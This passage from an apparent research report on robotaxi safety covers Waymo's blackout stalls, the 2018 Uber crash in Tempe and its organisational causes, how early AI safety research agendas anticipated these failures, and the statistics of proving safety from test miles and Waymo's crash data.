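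Removing most of the questions is probably better than hiring enough people to answer them all, since nobody can staff permanently for a city-wide blackout. But it also removes a safeguard when streets are most confusing. The 7,000 crossings offer some reassurance. If none led to a collision, as Waymo's account implies, a standard statistical rule puts the risk below about 1 in 2,300 per crossing with 95 per cent confidence. That limit is loose, because a fleet might make thousands of these crossings in one evening. It also covers crossings that a person had approved, so it does not measure how well the cars do alone.

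Outsiders can't easily check whether the changes are sufficient. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell supervisors how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity. It had also told state regulators little in January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Since July 2026, state law has required robotaxi companies to connect emergency crews by telephone to a human operator within 30 seconds, but the rule doesn't cover the cars' own requests.

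In a comparable incident in China, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, some with passengers inside. Police preliminarily attributed it to a system failure and reported no injuries. If they were right, the fault was in the operator's system, and changing how cars handle dark traffic lights would not have prevented it. The few cars that stalled in San Francisco's floods in November 2026 also shared a cause.

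Smith says that a system is arguably Level 3 instead of Level 4 if the car simply pauses in a busy lane to wait for help, in a way a human driver would not. Smith also argues that SAE should set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. Koopman and Wagner accepted a stop in the lane as a last resort. That is reasonable for one car with a broken steering motor, which blocks one lane until a tow truck comes, but when hundreds of cars stop this way, they block the tow trucks too.

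### Collisions, remote staff and fleets in the early agendas

The problem lists in the early agendas omit what a car should do after a collision, how it should use remote assistance, and what happens when many cars fail together. The agendas mostly concern whether one car, or one network inside it, would work correctly.

Koopman and Wagner's work counts as a hazard match for the Cruise crash. They recognised that a car without a driver must bring itself to safety when something goes wrong, and that this would be hard to design. But they did not describe a car that misclassifies a collision and causes further injury by pulling over. Pulling over was part of their remedy, though they proposed it for component failures, not for a car that had just hit someone. Koopman's 2024 criticism of the minimal risk condition came from studying this crash, so it can't count as foresight.

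Cruise's collision software turned a few intermittent detections into a definite side impact, which resembles the loss of uncertainty that McAllister and colleagues warned about. Cruise redacted much of Exponent's description of the software, so it is unclear whether the software discarded the uncertainty or never had a usable estimate of it. The mechanism match is therefore scored "unknown".

The nearest warning of what happened in the blackout was Amodei and colleagues' problem of scalable oversight, but it is a hazard match at best because it did not cover a sudden rush of requests from cars on the street. Varshney's reject option, which hands uncertain cases to a person, more closely resembles Waymo's confirmation checks, but Varshney did not consider what happens when too many cases arrive at once.

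In a 2019 survey of vehicle designs, Cheng and colleagues proposed that a car could check its camera's reading of a traffic light against a radio signal sent by the light. This would help if the camera failed, but a power cut could disable the light and its transmitter at the same time.

Dependability researchers already had a name for the underlying problem, common-mode failure. In the 2004 taxonomy by Avizienis and colleagues, this means that related faults defeat several supposedly separate parts. The early agendas applied this idea to the sensors within a car, but not to the cars within a fleet. Later, Smith and Matthew Wansley, another law professor, called for emergency planning that allowed for lost communications, obstructed roads, and "overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews". This clearly matches the mechanism of what happened in San Francisco, but it came after the first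 robotaxi fleets had stalled.

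## Safety management inside the companies

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, even though it carried a trained operator who was supposed to take over when the software failed. Investigators found problems with the software, the operator's conduct and the way Uber ran its test programme. The early research agendas had dealt mainly with software.

### The crash in Tempe

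At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, 380 feet from the nearest crossing. The car was travelling at 39 mph under the control of a developmental automated driving system built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which had been driving for about 19 minutes. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in its 2019 report, HAR-19/03.

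| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
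| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors worked, and radar detected Herzberg when the car was still about 350 feet away. The fault was in how the software predicted movement. It predicted each object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was normally to continue along the lane. But whenever Herzberg's classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, though a few in a row would have shown that she was moving sideways across the road.

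The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing the road, because it did not assign that goal to people away from a crossing. It could predict that they would cross only by using their observed movement, and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

Uber knew that people crossed roads in such places. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers there. Uber trained them with motorised dummies that stepped into the road away from crossings, but it did not account for jaywalkers in its software's design.

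### Why the car did not brake

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake, because Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second whenever avoiding a collision would require very hard braking. Uber worried that false alarms could make a car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to act, although no alert sounded when the delay began.

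After that second, the software would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Braking that hard could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

The delay probably mattered less than it seems. Uber limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by at most 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching full braking from a steady speed would take 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, a car that began braking at once within those limits would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph. Uber later let the braking build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 mph. To prevent the crash, the software had to predict her path several seconds earlier. In Uber's simulation, the September 2018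 version did this and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact.

The Volvo had left the factory with its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off whenever the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. With its braking system active, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, which favours Volvo. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, restaged the crash with a dummy and also found that the standard car avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

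After the crash, Uber ended the interference by changing its radars' frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's commands should take priority. When testing resumed that December, Volvo's braking system stayed on.

### The operator and her supervisors

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had a television show streaming on her phone throughout the trip. Video from inside the car showed her looking down for 34 per cent of the time it was moving on public roads. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and respond in time.

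The Uber operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Those uneventful trips would have encouraged the same complacency that affects private drivers using driver assistance, but Uber had more control over its operators than a carmaker has over its customers. It trained them, banned phones and filmed them at work.

Uber's supervisors rarely checked the video of operators, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber's policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a car, but it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The true number of violations was probably higher, because Uber checked so rarely.

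Until autumn 2017, each Uber car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. Uber then gave both jobs to one operator, who recorded events on a tablet. It told investigators that this let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people. A second person in the car might have seen Herzberg, and would almost certainly have noticed that the operator was watching a television show.

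Uber's test division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also acted as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. The same person was therefore responsible for running the tests and for deciding whether they were safe enough.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture (the shared values and habits that shape how an organisation manages danger). It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

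Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. Vasquez, the only person held criminally responsible, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### Was the technical fault beside the point?

Raji and Dobbe used the Tempe crash and the Williston Tesla crash to argue that AI safety research was focused on the wrong problem. In their view, technical failures were to be expected in unfinished systems, and the important question was whether the safeguards around those systems worked. In both crashes, people had neglected the safeguards. Raji and Dobbe concluded more broadly that AI failures are "hardly ever attributed to a technological malfunction" in official accounts, which usually describe people and institutions that did not work together.

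They overstated the NTSB's finding when they wrote that the agency had declared Uber's safety culture the official cause of the crash. The NTSB had identified it as the source of the contributing factors. The mistake matters little, because the probable-cause statement doesn't mention the software's classification errors.

Their sample is a bigger weakness. Only two of the paper's four case studies concern cars (the others are about Netflix and IBM's Watson). The researchers chose each case because it fitted a category from Amodei and colleagues' list. That is a reasonable way to test whether a category is useful, but it can't establish how often accidents have organisational causes.

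Who investigates a failure also affects which causes are reported. Both car cases rely on NTSB investigations, which routinely examine management, training and regulation. In a recall report, a company has to describe a defect in its product. Waymo's filings on floods, school buses and closed lanes therefore describe software, and a researcher who relied on them would conclude that nearly all failures are technical. The filings do not show whether anyone at Waymo had raised the problems earlier, or why tests before release missed them.

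When a safeguard fails to prevent a crash, something else has already gone wrong, so both failures cause the crash and it makes little sense to call one of them the real cause. For example, if the operator of an Uber test car had to intervene once every 10,000 miles, and a distracted operator missed one in three of those moments, there would be one crash every 30,000 miles. An attentive operator who missed one in 50 would reduce the rate to one crash every 500,000 miles. Software that was about 17 times more reliable would achieve the same rate with the distracted operator.

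But one remedy is much harder than the other. Making immature software 17 times more reliable could take years, whereas Uber already had cameras in its cars and needed only to assign people to watch the recordings. Raji and Dobbe's argument is strongest as advice about where an early test programme should focus its effort. It applies less well to a robotaxi with nobody in the driving seat, where safety depends much more on the software.

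### Older theories of organisational accidents

The claim that organisations cause accidents would have been familiar to safety researchers outside AI. They had spent decades studying how this happens, following disasters in nuclear power, chemical manufacturing and spaceflight.

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) argued that some systems will inevitably have accidents because their parts interact in ways nobody can follow (complexity) and problems spread before anyone can stop them (tight coupling). *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applied this theory to AI and argued that adding AI components makes a system harder to understand and such accidents more common. The Tempe crash is a poor example of this kind of accident. The interference between the two radar systems was the kind of interaction Perrow described, but Uber knew about it and chose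 to switch one system off. The crash also involved a person crossing a road and an operator watching television, both of which are easy to understand.

In a 1997 paper on risk management, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave a better description of how companies become less safe. Companies are always under pressure to save money and effort, and their staff respond with many small changes that each seem sensible. Together, these changes move the work closer to the point where accidents happen. Rasmussen thought that systems with several layers of protection were especially prone to this, because removing one layer has no visible effect while the others still work. After Uber removed the second operator from its cars, they drove for months without a fatal crash. That record would not have shown a manager that the remaining operator was now the only protection against several known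 weaknesses in the software.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson of MIT treats safety as a problem of control. She argues that accidents happen when an organisation fails to enforce the limits that keep its system safe, at any level from the machine to the regulator. Each level needs a rule, the power to enforce it, and feedback on whether people are following it. Uber had a rule against phones and the power to dismiss people, but it had almost no feedback because nobody watched the videos. Arizona, one level up, did not require companies to apply before testing with an operator in the car.

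An analyst who knew nothing about neural networks could have used Leveson's method before the crash to ask how Uber would find out that an operator had stopped watching.

Hindsight can distort judgements of safety culture, because almost any company will appear to have had a bad one once somebody has died. Williams and Yampolskiy note that Perrow's supporters thought theories of gradual organisational decline were useful only after the event. Parts of the case against Uber may rely on hindsight. For instance, the NTSB cited the company's failure to carry out its own drug-testing policy, although it found that drugs had not impaired the operator. Other evidence does not depend on hindsight, because Uber had recorded 18 violations of the phone rule before the crash, and anyone who read that list in February 2018 could have predicted that more operators were using phones.

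Macrae (2021) began an article in *Risk Analysis* on failures of autonomous systems with the Uber crash, and combined the technical and organisational accounts. He identified five sources of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people know and fail to know) and cultural. Combining the accounts is more useful than choosing between them, though the article appeared three years after the crash.

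### What the safety engineers wrote about management

None of the early research agendas lists a company neglecting its own safeguards as a problem. Varshney came closest in 2016 by discussing procedural safeguards such as audits. Koopman and Wagner put non-technical factors outside the scope of their 2016 paper on testing.

That decision applied only to the 2016 paper, and Koopman and Wagner's other work was broader. Koopman and Wagner (2014), in *Transportation CPS Safety Challenges*, named "a realistic role for human oversight" among the problems still to solve. Koopman and Wagner (2017), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, suggested that the biggest challenge might be creating a single end-to-end process for design and deployment. This is closer to safety management than anything in the 2016 list, but it concerns how engineers coordinate their work, and a company could have an excellent design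 process and still not watch its camera recordings.

A month before the crash, *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* (Menon and Alexander, 2018) discussed how engineers trade capability against risk and how a design can transfer risk from one group to another. Uber's suppression of braking is a good example of both. It gave the people in the car a smoother ride and spared the company false alarms, but it put anyone in the road at greater risk when the alarm was real. Identifying this trade-off, however, does not explain why a company would make it without adequate protection.

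Two further papers came out in 2019, too late to forecast the Tempe crash. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019), by a group that included the safety engineer John McDermid and specialists in law and ethics, examines three gaps. Designers cannot fully specify what an autonomous system should do, people may not have enough control over its decisions to deserve blame for them, and victims may have nobody to claim compensation from. The paper traces all three gaps to the same root causes, none of them organisational: a complex environment, a complex system, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. For brevity, it also uses "manufacturer" for everyone from individual programmers to whole companies, which makes conflicts inside a company hard to discuss.

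The paper gives the example of a network that might rate an object as 83 per cent likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame and only 26 per cent likely in the next, although a person would see no difference between the two. Uber's software had shown much the same instability the year before.

Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, mentioned organisation and culture only as part of a heading in a British code of practice on vehicle security. But they did describe a management problem relevant to Uber, in which developers often begin with a trial vehicle, concentrate on making it work, and plan to add assurance as it becomes a product. They warned that nobody can judge how far to trust a component without a clear account of its eventual use. Uber's test car fitted their description of an early trial vehicle, but it was already driving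 among pedestrians at 45 mph.

It is odd that the earlier agendas omitted safety management, because the engineers' own standard, ISO 26262, has required companies to create and sustain a safety culture since its first edition in 2011. That requirement is in the part of the standard on management, whereas Salay and colleagues concentrated on the parts that would not work for machine learning. Management requirements apply equally to learned software, so they did not need a new paper. Leaving them out was sensible provided that companies building such software already followed them. A ride-hailing company that had entered the car business in 2015 was less likely to do so than an established carmaker.

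SAE published voluntary guidelines for road tests of prototype automated vehicles in March 2015, three years before the crash. The guidelines covered the training and oversight of operators.

### Rules and standards since the crash

Uber changed its practices first. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it had put two people in each car and set up an independent safety department. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The company also began to build a safety management system, a formal arrangement for assigning responsibility for safety, assessing risks, checking that controls work and training staff. It expected this to take four to five years, but sold the division to Aurora, another developer of automated vehicles, about two years later.

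The NTSB asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing an ADS on public roads, and to evaluate each assessment. By late 2019 only 16 companies had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 held permits to test in California. NHTSA (2020) replied to the recommendations by letter in March 2020, and the assessments remained voluntary. In January 2025 the agency proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would examine a company's safety case and safety management system.

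Some states went further. Pennsylvania issued guidance in July 2018, and officials said the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. Companies testing above 25 mph had to use two people or give a single operator enhanced training. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there applied. A 2022 state law made approval compulsory. Arizona had not changed its rules by the time the NTSB reported.

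Industry standards developed more quickly than federal rules. Koopman's company, Edge Case Research, helped develop UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products that appeared in 2020. The standard focuses more on finished vehicles than on testing. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published advice on overseeing test drivers in 2019 and on safety management systems in 2021.

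Europe made safety management part of vehicle approval. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without supervision and requires manufacturers to show that they have a safety management system. A 2022 EU regulation applies a similar requirement to fully automated vehicles and has officials audit the system. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft global regulation on automated driving that takes the same approach. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it an offence for a company to withhold or falsify safety information, the conduct at the centre of the Cruise case.

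*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) considers how complexity creates uncertainty for both the engineers who assess automated driving and the authorities who regulate it.

It is much harder to establish whether these requirements prevent crashes. The NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had measured the effect of the states' rules. Cruise described a safety management system in its public safety report a year before it omitted the dragging from its reports to NHTSA. Waymo has a safety board and a field safety committee, which approved its school bus repair and its recalls, yet its cars still entered closed freeway lanes after two attempts to prevent this. Such committees make it clear who made a decision and when, which alone would have been an improvement at Uber, but they don't ensure that the decision is correct.

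### Tempe scored against the early warnings

| What went wrong | Nearest earlier warning | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction depended on one uncertain classification at a time | McAllister and colleagues, 2017 | Mechanism match |
| The software deleted earlier positions after each change | None | No match |
| The design did not expect people to cross away from crossings | Koopman and Wagner, 2016 | Hazard match |
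| The operator stopped watching | Human-factors research; Salay and colleagues, 2017 | Mechanism match |
| Uber removed one safeguard and neglected another | Rasmussen, 1997 | Mechanism match, outside the agendas |

McAllister and colleagues had warned about the danger of relying on a single best guess. Uber's prediction software did this, even though the evidence for each classification was so weak that the classification kept changing. If the software had used a probability for each class, a possible pedestrian could have remained in the calculation. McAllister and colleagues did not foresee that engineers would also discard the object's history.

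Koopman and Wagner's warning about incomplete requirements counts only as a hazard match here, as it does elsewhere in this report. The simple monitor they recommended as a remedy is a better match, because Volvo's emergency braking was a fairly close equivalent and Uber had disabled it.

Rasmussen's account is general, but it excludes crashes in which every layer of protection was intact, so it meets the test for a mechanism match. Because it was about industry as a whole, the credit goes to organisational research rather than to any forecast about self-driving cars. Neither Rasmussen's work nor the early agendas include an estimate of how often test programmes would fail in this way.

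An auditor who visited Uber in early 2018 with only the early research agendas could have found that the software's classifications were unstable, and perhaps that it did not account for jaywalkers. SAE's 2015 guidelines would have been more useful for discovering that nobody was watching the camera recordings.

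## Whether test miles can prove safety

Uber's test cars had driven for months without killing anyone before the Tempe crash. That was poor evidence of safety, because human drivers rarely kill anyone either. The United States has about one death for every 92 million miles driven. Researchers used this rate in 2016 to make the most quantitative claim in the early literature, that no company could drive enough test miles before launch to prove its cars were safe.

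### How many miles without a death

Suppose a car causes deaths at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is *e*^(−*rn*). A tester who wants confidence *C* that the true rate is below *r* needs a distance so long that a car with that rate would get through it without a death only 1 − *C* of the time. Setting *e*^(−*rn*) equal to 1 − *C* gives:

*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

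In their 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher would take 275 million miles without a death (−ln(0.05), or 3.00, divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

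A car with half the death rate of human drivers would probably fail a test that required 275 million miles without a death. It would average 1.5 deaths over that distance, so its chance of having none would be only 22 per cent.

A tester can continue after a death, but the required distance grows. With one death recorded, *n* must be long enough that a car with the human rate would have a 95 per cent chance of at least two deaths. Solving *e*^(−*rn*)(1 + *rn*) = 0.05 gives *rn* = 4.74.

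| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Kalra and Paddock also asked two harder questions, and repeated all three for injuries and crashes, which are far more common than deaths.

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rate no worse than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
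| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| An improvement of 20% on human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The same 100 cars would need about 500 years to reach the last figure for deaths. Within days of the report, Peter Bishop of the safety consultancy Adelard suggested counting crashes instead, in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. He reasoned that seat belts and air bags would still stop most crashes from becoming fatal. Counting crashes would take about a million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each.

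### A billion hours between failures

Koopman and Wagner set a much stricter target in their 2016 paper on testing. They imagined a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, and allowed the fleet one catastrophic computing failure every 1,000 days, or one per billion hours. That rate is close to what regulators expect of aircraft. At 25 mph, a billion hours is 25 billion miles, and a tester would need to drive 75 billion miles without a failure to have 95 per cent confidence that the cars met the target. The target is about 270 times stricter than the death rate from human driving, although the two are not quite comparable because the target covers only computing failures.

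Aviation researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA had reached the same conclusion in 1993. They showed that testing could not measure a rate as low as one failure per billion hours, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years for a single machine. They also considered running several separately written programs side by side, which would allow each program to be much less reliable if the programs failed independently. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places, and testing for independence at these rates would take as long as testing the whole system.

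Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini treated the question that year as one about belief. If an engineer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and a system runs for *n* hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another *m* hours without failing is *n*/(*n* + *m*). Its chance of running for another *n* hours is therefore only 50 per cent. By the same formula, a car that had driven a million miles without a death would have about a 1 per cent chance of driving another 92 million without one. This is too pessimistic for a real car, because its designers already know something about it. Strigini (2025), in a post to the same mailing list as Bishop's, recalled the paper's finding that test flights before an airliner's certification added almost nothing to what its makers could already claim.

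### What engineers know before the first mile

Littlewood and Strigini's approach allows evidence from design and analysis. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, built on this with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only the beliefs they can defend, such as 90 per cent confidence that the car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human one. The method then makes the least favourable assumptions about everything they left unstated. It assumes that a good car only just meets the target, and that a bad one is only just worse than a human driver, which makes it hard to detect.

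If the engineers' belief is *θ*, the target rate is *ε* and the human rate is *r*, their confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers after *n* miles without a death is:

*θe*^(−*εn*) / [*θe*^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)*e*^(−*rn*)]

With *θ* at 90 per cent and *ε* at a tenth of the human rate, the car needs 76 million miles to reach 95 per cent confidence. With *θ* at 50 per cent, it needs 300 million, more than Kalra and Paddock's figure.

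Strong prior confidence can therefore make the test feasible, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also noted, but the 90 per cent confidence is hard to justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a follow-up to the work by Zhao and colleagues, observed that machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining such confidence. Salay and colleagues had made much the same complaint about ISO 26262. A shorter test was therefore hardest to justify for the engineers who most needed one.

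### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. That is very close to Kalra and Paddock's first figure. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports that federal law requires. The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For crashes with any reported injury, it also raises the benchmark to allow for the 32 per cent that nobody reports to the police. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

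| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions. The intervals are computed as if the human benchmark were exact, so they reflect chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not errors in the comparison.

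Waymo's researchers published the method in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo's vehicles had 80 per cent fewer injury crashes and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles than human drivers would have had. Their later paper extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. In Waymo's current data, its vehicles had 15 injury crashes of that kind, against an expected 404 for human drivers. The reduction in rear-end crashes is much smaller, with 88 against an expected 169.

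Insurance claims support the same conclusion and don't depend on police reports. A study with the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million Waymo miles and found 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than among drivers in general, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with people driving recent models with modern safety features, the reduction was still 90 per cent. This second comparison answers the objection that newer cars are safer anyway, which is a serious problem for Tesla's figures because they compare new cars with old ones.

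### How independent researchers see the record

Waymo employees took part in all of these studies. The best outside check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. Its researchers reviewed the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers in the same places. Given chance variation in the 64, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 59 to 75 per cent. Waymo had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, which is very close to its own result.

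The two sources' results differ more for San Francisco. IIHS found a reduction of 35 per cent there, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes and 84 per cent fewer crashes in which an air bag deployed. They measured different outcomes over different periods, but Waymo's weighting probably also matters. Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles. San Francisco therefore accounts for more than half of the human injury crashes in the benchmark. Without that city, Waymo's overall reduction would still be large, at 73 per cent instead of 82.

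Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, collected further objections from academics. Henry Liu, who directs a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, pointed out that Waymo's cars had driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. This is a good reason not to compare the cars with national averages. It matters less for Waymo's own comparison, which excludes freeways for both its cars and human drivers and weights the remaining driving by location.

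Koopman pointed out that empty cars can lower a robotaxi's injury count without making it crash less. If a robotaxi is empty half the time and carries one person the other half, it carries 0.5 people on average. A human-driven taxi that alternates between one person and two carries 1.5, so the robotaxi would injure a third as many occupants even if it crashed just as often. Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half their miles in California, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). But a Waymo car's air bags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with air bag deployments have fallen by as much as injury crashes, so empty seats can explain only a little of the drop in injuries.

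Missy Cummings of George Mason University objected that Waymo's remote staff contribute to its safety record by an unknown amount. People outside the car benefit from the cars and staff working together, so the record is still a fair measure of what Waymo now operates. The record might not hold if Waymo had many more cars per remote worker.

The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and some critics would prefer to compare against sober, attentive ones. Waymo says nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers travel. But their injury-crash rate would have to be less than a fifth of the current benchmark to cancel the whole reduction in injury crashes.

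In a widely reported analysis, researchers at Hunter College and the group Open Plans concluded in July 2026 that Waymo's cars had 1.5 times as many crashes involving death or serious injury per mile as New York's for-hire drivers. They later retracted the comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026). Professional drivers remain a reasonable benchmark, but this analysis can't be used to set it.

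The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* answers the complaint that most of the research comes from Waymo by saying that the data were public and nobody else had done the work. The IIHS study has since filled part of that gap. There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars have a better injury record on city streets than the average human driver.

### What the record leaves open about deaths

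Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. In its first 127 million miles, its cars were in two fatal crashes, though Zipper reports that they were not directly responsible for either. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) reports that in one of them, in January 2025, a human driver going 98 mph hit a line of cars at a San Francisco red light where an empty Waymo was waiting. The impact killed someone in another car, which bumped the Waymo.

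Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, divided the miles by the deaths and got one death per 64 million miles, compared with about one per 80 million for American drivers. With only two deaths, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 525 million.

The units also differ. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had a crash in 100 miles. The national death rate is based on the miles driven by all cars, like the first figure, while Waymo's is based only on its own miles, like the second. Raifman's comparison therefore makes Waymo look worse than it should. Leaving out the crashes in which Waymo was blameless would make it look better than it should, since human drivers' figures include blameless drivers too.

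The data on serious injuries limit how high the rate of fatal crashes could be. Any fatal crash in Waymo's five areas up to June 2026 must be among the three crashes in its most severe category. Three crashes in 271 million miles put the fatal crash rate below about 2.9 per 100 million miles, with 95 per cent confidence. This rules out a disastrous death rate, but not one twice the human rate. In August 2026 a Waymo was in another fatal crash in Dallas, which is outside those areas. Police said a car had hit a man and thrown him into the Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

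Fewer injuries suggest fewer deaths, as Bishop proposed, but they don't rule out software faults that kill people in ways human drivers don't. Cars that avoid most ordinary crashes should also avoid most of the deaths those crashes cause. In simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But a software fault that caused 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles would by itself push the death rate above that of human drivers. It would add only 0.015 to Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is too small an increase to notice.

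If the two deaths that Zipper reported were the only ones, the simple test would require 578 million miles. At Waymo's recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, its cars would reach that total in another year and a half. Koopman thinks a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles, which they would reach nearly nine years from now at the same pace.

### Companies without a denominator

No comparable figures exist for Tesla's robotaxis because only Waymo volunteers its mileage, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). An IIHS spokesperson told Zipper that the data on Tesla's and Zoox's services were too limited to support any conclusion. In its own study, IIHS counted 50 crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox but could not calculate a crash rate for either company. Chinese operators such as Baidu also do not appear to have published crash and mileage figures by city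 with a comparison to human drivers on the same roads.

Waymo's results don't show how safe robotaxis are in general. Companies with good safety records have more reason to publish their data than those with bad ones, so the available data probably make the industry look safer than it is.

### Adding up different software and different cities

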